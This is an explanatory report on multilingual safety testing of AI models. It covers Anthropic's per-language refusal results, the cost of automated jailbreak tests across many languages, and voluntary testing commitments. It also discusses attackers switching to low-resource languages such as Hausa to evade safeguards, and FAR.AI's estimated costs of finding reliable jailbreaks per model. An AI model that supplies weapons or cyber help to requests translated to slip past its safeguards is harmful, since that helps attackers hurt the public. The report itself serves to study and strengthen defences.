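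In a country with few controls on biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

These tests are harder to staff than those described so far. A Hausa speaker can recognise a refusal but may not know whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the Forum wants evaluators who combine native fluency with subject expertise. Export-control laws may limit who can see the prompts, and every translator or translation service that handles them could leak them. These constraints make it more expensive to add a language to weapons tests than to hate speech tests, for example, although wide coverage matters most for weapons.

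### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's published tests give one example of current coverage. In 2025, the company ran an abridged set of single-message tests on Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, covers seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, announced an upgrade in November.)

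The seven languages use six scripts and are very widely spoken, so most of them would probably be in the Forum's first tier. None is from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. Zulu, Swahili, Bengali and Javanese are all missing, although several earlier experiments found high attack success rates in them.

Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and measured how often its answers did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% with no added instructions through the API, the interface that other companies use to build on the model. It was 99.53% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, where the model has standing instructions on how to behave. Each rate combines all seven languages, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts alongside the rates.

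It is possible to work out how much these averages could conceal. If every language and policy area had the same number of prompts, the limits would be:

| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of harmful answers | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Highest possible rate in one language | 37% | 3.3% |
| Highest possible rate for one policy area in one language | 100% | 53% |

The failure rate in one language could be 37% only if the model never failed in the other six, which is very unlikely. But rates of 4% in six languages and 13% in the seventh are plausible and would produce the same API average. The Claude.ai result is much more reassuring, since even the worst case for a whole language is low. The model could still have a serious weakness in, for example, Korean requests about one subject.

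The averages for over-refusal hide less variation between languages. Across the seven languages, the model refused an average of 0% of harmless requests through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Because a rate can't be negative, the 0% average means the API rate was zero or nearly zero in every language.

Some of the harmful answers were also less harmful than the label suggests. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted against the model discouraged drug use but included practical detail. The company attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to the subject of illegal substances. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again attributes a slight drop mainly to that subject. A breakdown by language would be as useful for finding faults as one by subject, and it would require a longer table but no new tests. Developers still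 need this breakdown when they test more languages, as the Qwen team's single average for 30 less prominent languages showed.

The Forum recommends that developers report separate results for each language, type of harm and method of attack, and for each dialect or script where it matters. It also recommends reporting how often graders disagreed. It doesn't specify whether developers should publish all of this, though they could avoid guiding attackers by fixing weaknesses first.

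Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it adds to the finished product. The results therefore describe the model alone or, on Claude.ai, the model with its instructions. The Forum wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately so they can tell which layer failed.

Outside testers attacked the finished safeguards against cyber misuse. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Neither found a way to get a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic also used a program that plays the attacker, which could call the model up to 400 times per task and go back to try another approach. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do than a fixed list of requests, but Anthropic doesn't state in its account of the work which languages were used. If all of it was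 in English, it provides little evidence about the filters in Hindi or Korean. Letting the program switch languages would be an easy way to find out more.

### The cost of testing more languages

Automated tests in more languages are cheap. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five leading models of the time in all 24 official languages of the European Union. In each language, they sent every model 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. They used Google Translate for the translations and a small model to classify the answers. The 24,000 answers cost about $135.

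They then estimated how the odds of a harmful answer change with a language's share of Common Crawl. The odds were clearly higher in languages with less text for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. For GPT-4o, they were about twice as high in a language with a hundredth as much text, which would raise a 5% rate of harmful answers to about 9.5%. They found no clear relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.1 405B. None of the five models refused harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text.

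The study shares some weaknesses with other automated tests. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful Latvian prompts that models had answered and found that two had become harmless in translation. They also didn't compare the model's classifications with human ones. Testing 100 prompts per language is enough to detect a trend over 24 languages but not to identify the worst one.

Current models cost more to run, though not prohibitively. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Sending 300 prompts in each of 200 languages would produce 60,000 answers. At 100 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer, this would cost about $2,450. Even if extra tokens in low-resource languages doubled or tripled the bill, it would still be far below the earlier estimate of $114,000 for having people write the prompts. A developer that tests only a few languages therefore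 saves little on computing. Reliable translations and people who can check the results are the main expense.

Kanepajs and colleagues propose that the EU require developers of the most capable models to report such tests. Developers would report results on general ability in the 24 official languages, but on jailbreaks in all natural languages. The Forum makes the same distinction. Only 2.2 million people in the EU have a low-resource official language as their mother tongue, so a developer who prioritized languages by number of speakers would test these last.

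Nobody could test all natural languages in depth, so a workable rule would have to allow broad automated screening for most of them. Kanepajs and colleagues don't propose a pass mark, because no benchmark is authoritative enough to base one on. They expect that publishing results would lead developers to compete, and that stricter standards could follow. Since companies sell the same models worldwide, people outside the EU would benefit too.

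### Voluntary commitments and a shared benchmark

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI) signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments concerns testing AI in different languages and cultures, and the other concerns data on how people and industries use it.

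The commitments are voluntary, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes, and accounts of what the signatories promised differ somewhat. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* describes a clear but nonbinding requirement that developers test their models in multiple languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes a looser description from the Indian IT ministry, in which companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages.

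The ministry says the aim is to make AI systems effective across languages, which is different from making them hard to misuse. A company could meet that aim by improving its model's answers to medical questions in Tamil, without testing how the model responds to harmful requests in Tamil. The improvement would help Tamil speakers, but it would also make harmful answers in Tamil more useful to an attacker. The new datasets and expertise would reduce that risk only if developers also used them for safety tests.

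A shared benchmark could make results from different companies comparable. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs one called AILuminate, which covers 12 areas of harm. The Frontier Model Forum says it is available in Chinese, English and French, with Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil planned. Five of these eight languages are also among Anthropic's seven, so once the planned languages are added, the two sets of tests will together cover ten languages, none of which comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

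This overlap is somewhat useful because an outside benchmark can check a company's own results, but it does little to help developers find where attackers will get through. The Forum also notes that benchmarks like AILuminate tend to concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with little coverage of weapons or advanced cyberattacks in languages other than English.

### Two reasons to write in Hausa

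A harmful request in Hausa can come from an attacker who speaks Hausa and finds it easiest to write in, or from one who would normally write in English but chose Hausa because the safeguards are weaker. The requests may be identical, but they support different decisions about which languages to protect. Attackers of the first kind give a developer reason to protect the languages spoken where crime or terrorism is common, which corresponds to the Forum's criterion of regional threat activity. Attackers of the second kind could use any language, so the location of known threats doesn't help predict which one they will choose.

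Real cases are often hard to sort in this way. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, opens with a passing mention of Boko Haram consulting ChatGPT, but the language isn't given. Boko Haram is a jihadist group based in north-eastern Nigeria, where many people speak Hausa or Kanuri, so a member might write in either language simply because they speak it. Such a request would not show that the group had looked for a gap in the safeguards, though the gap might have helped it anyway.

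The sequence of a user's messages is better evidence of intent than the language alone. Someone who is refused in English, sends the same request in Hausa a minute later and then asks for an English translation has very probably chosen Hausa to avoid the safeguards. Someone who tries Zulu, Hmong and Guarani in one evening is very probably trying to avoid them too. A person who has written to the chatbot in Hausa for months probably didn't choose the language for that reason.

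The company can also check whether the language made a difference by translating the successful request into English, sending it to the same version of the model a few dozen times, and measuring how often the safeguards stop it. If they stop the English version 95% of the time and the Hausa version 40% of the time, the weakness in Hausa probably mattered, whatever the person intended. If the two rates are about the same, the attack would have worked in English too, and better safeguards in Hausa alone would not have prevented it.

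A threat report (a company's account of misuse it has found) would therefore be much more useful to other developers if it gave the language used in each case, whether the same account had tried another language first, and how the safeguards handled an English version. None of these details would reveal the prompt.

### What a missing case can show

A report that lists no translation attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. A case appears only if the company notices it, recognises the role of language and decides to publish it. Suppose that a company publishes half of the translation attacks it notices. The number of attacks that would make complete silence unlikely, with a chance of less than 5%, depends on how many it notices:

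| Share of attacks noticed | Share that reach the public record | Attacks needed before silence is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 600 |

If a company monitors English well and Hausa badly, an empty record is good evidence of few attacks in English but very weak evidence in Hausa. The table also assumes that the company notices each attack independently. If one person makes all 59 attempts from one account, the company may notice all of them or none, which makes an empty record even harder to interpret.

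Even if a developer is right that no attacks have occurred in a language, its safeguards there may be weak, since attackers may have easier options, as Florêncio and Herley argued. The developer can check by comparing its record of attacks with its own tests. If its testers succeed with 15% of harmful requests in Hausa and it has found no real attacks in that language, strong safeguards can't be the reason. Either attackers haven't tried or the developer hasn't noticed, and in both cases the weakness can still be exploited.

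### When another model is easier

Attackers who fail with one model can try another, which may be easier than trying a different language. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for four leading models, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI's program combined known techniques into a vast range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. These figures apply to the tools and attacks FAR.AI used, and a different method, such as prompting in an untested language, might be cheaper.

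Whether Claude's safeguards are weak in Hausa hardly matters to an attacker who would be satisfied with an answer from Grok 4.5, but it matters a great deal to one who needs the best available model. If some language gave reliable access to Fable 5 for $500 of effort, it would cut the attacker's cost by more than 96%. A $500 route into Grok 4.5 would be useless to anyone who knew about the $58 one. Gaps between languages therefore matter more as a developer blocks other attacks, and the companies with the strongest safeguards in English have the most to lose from a language they haven't tested.
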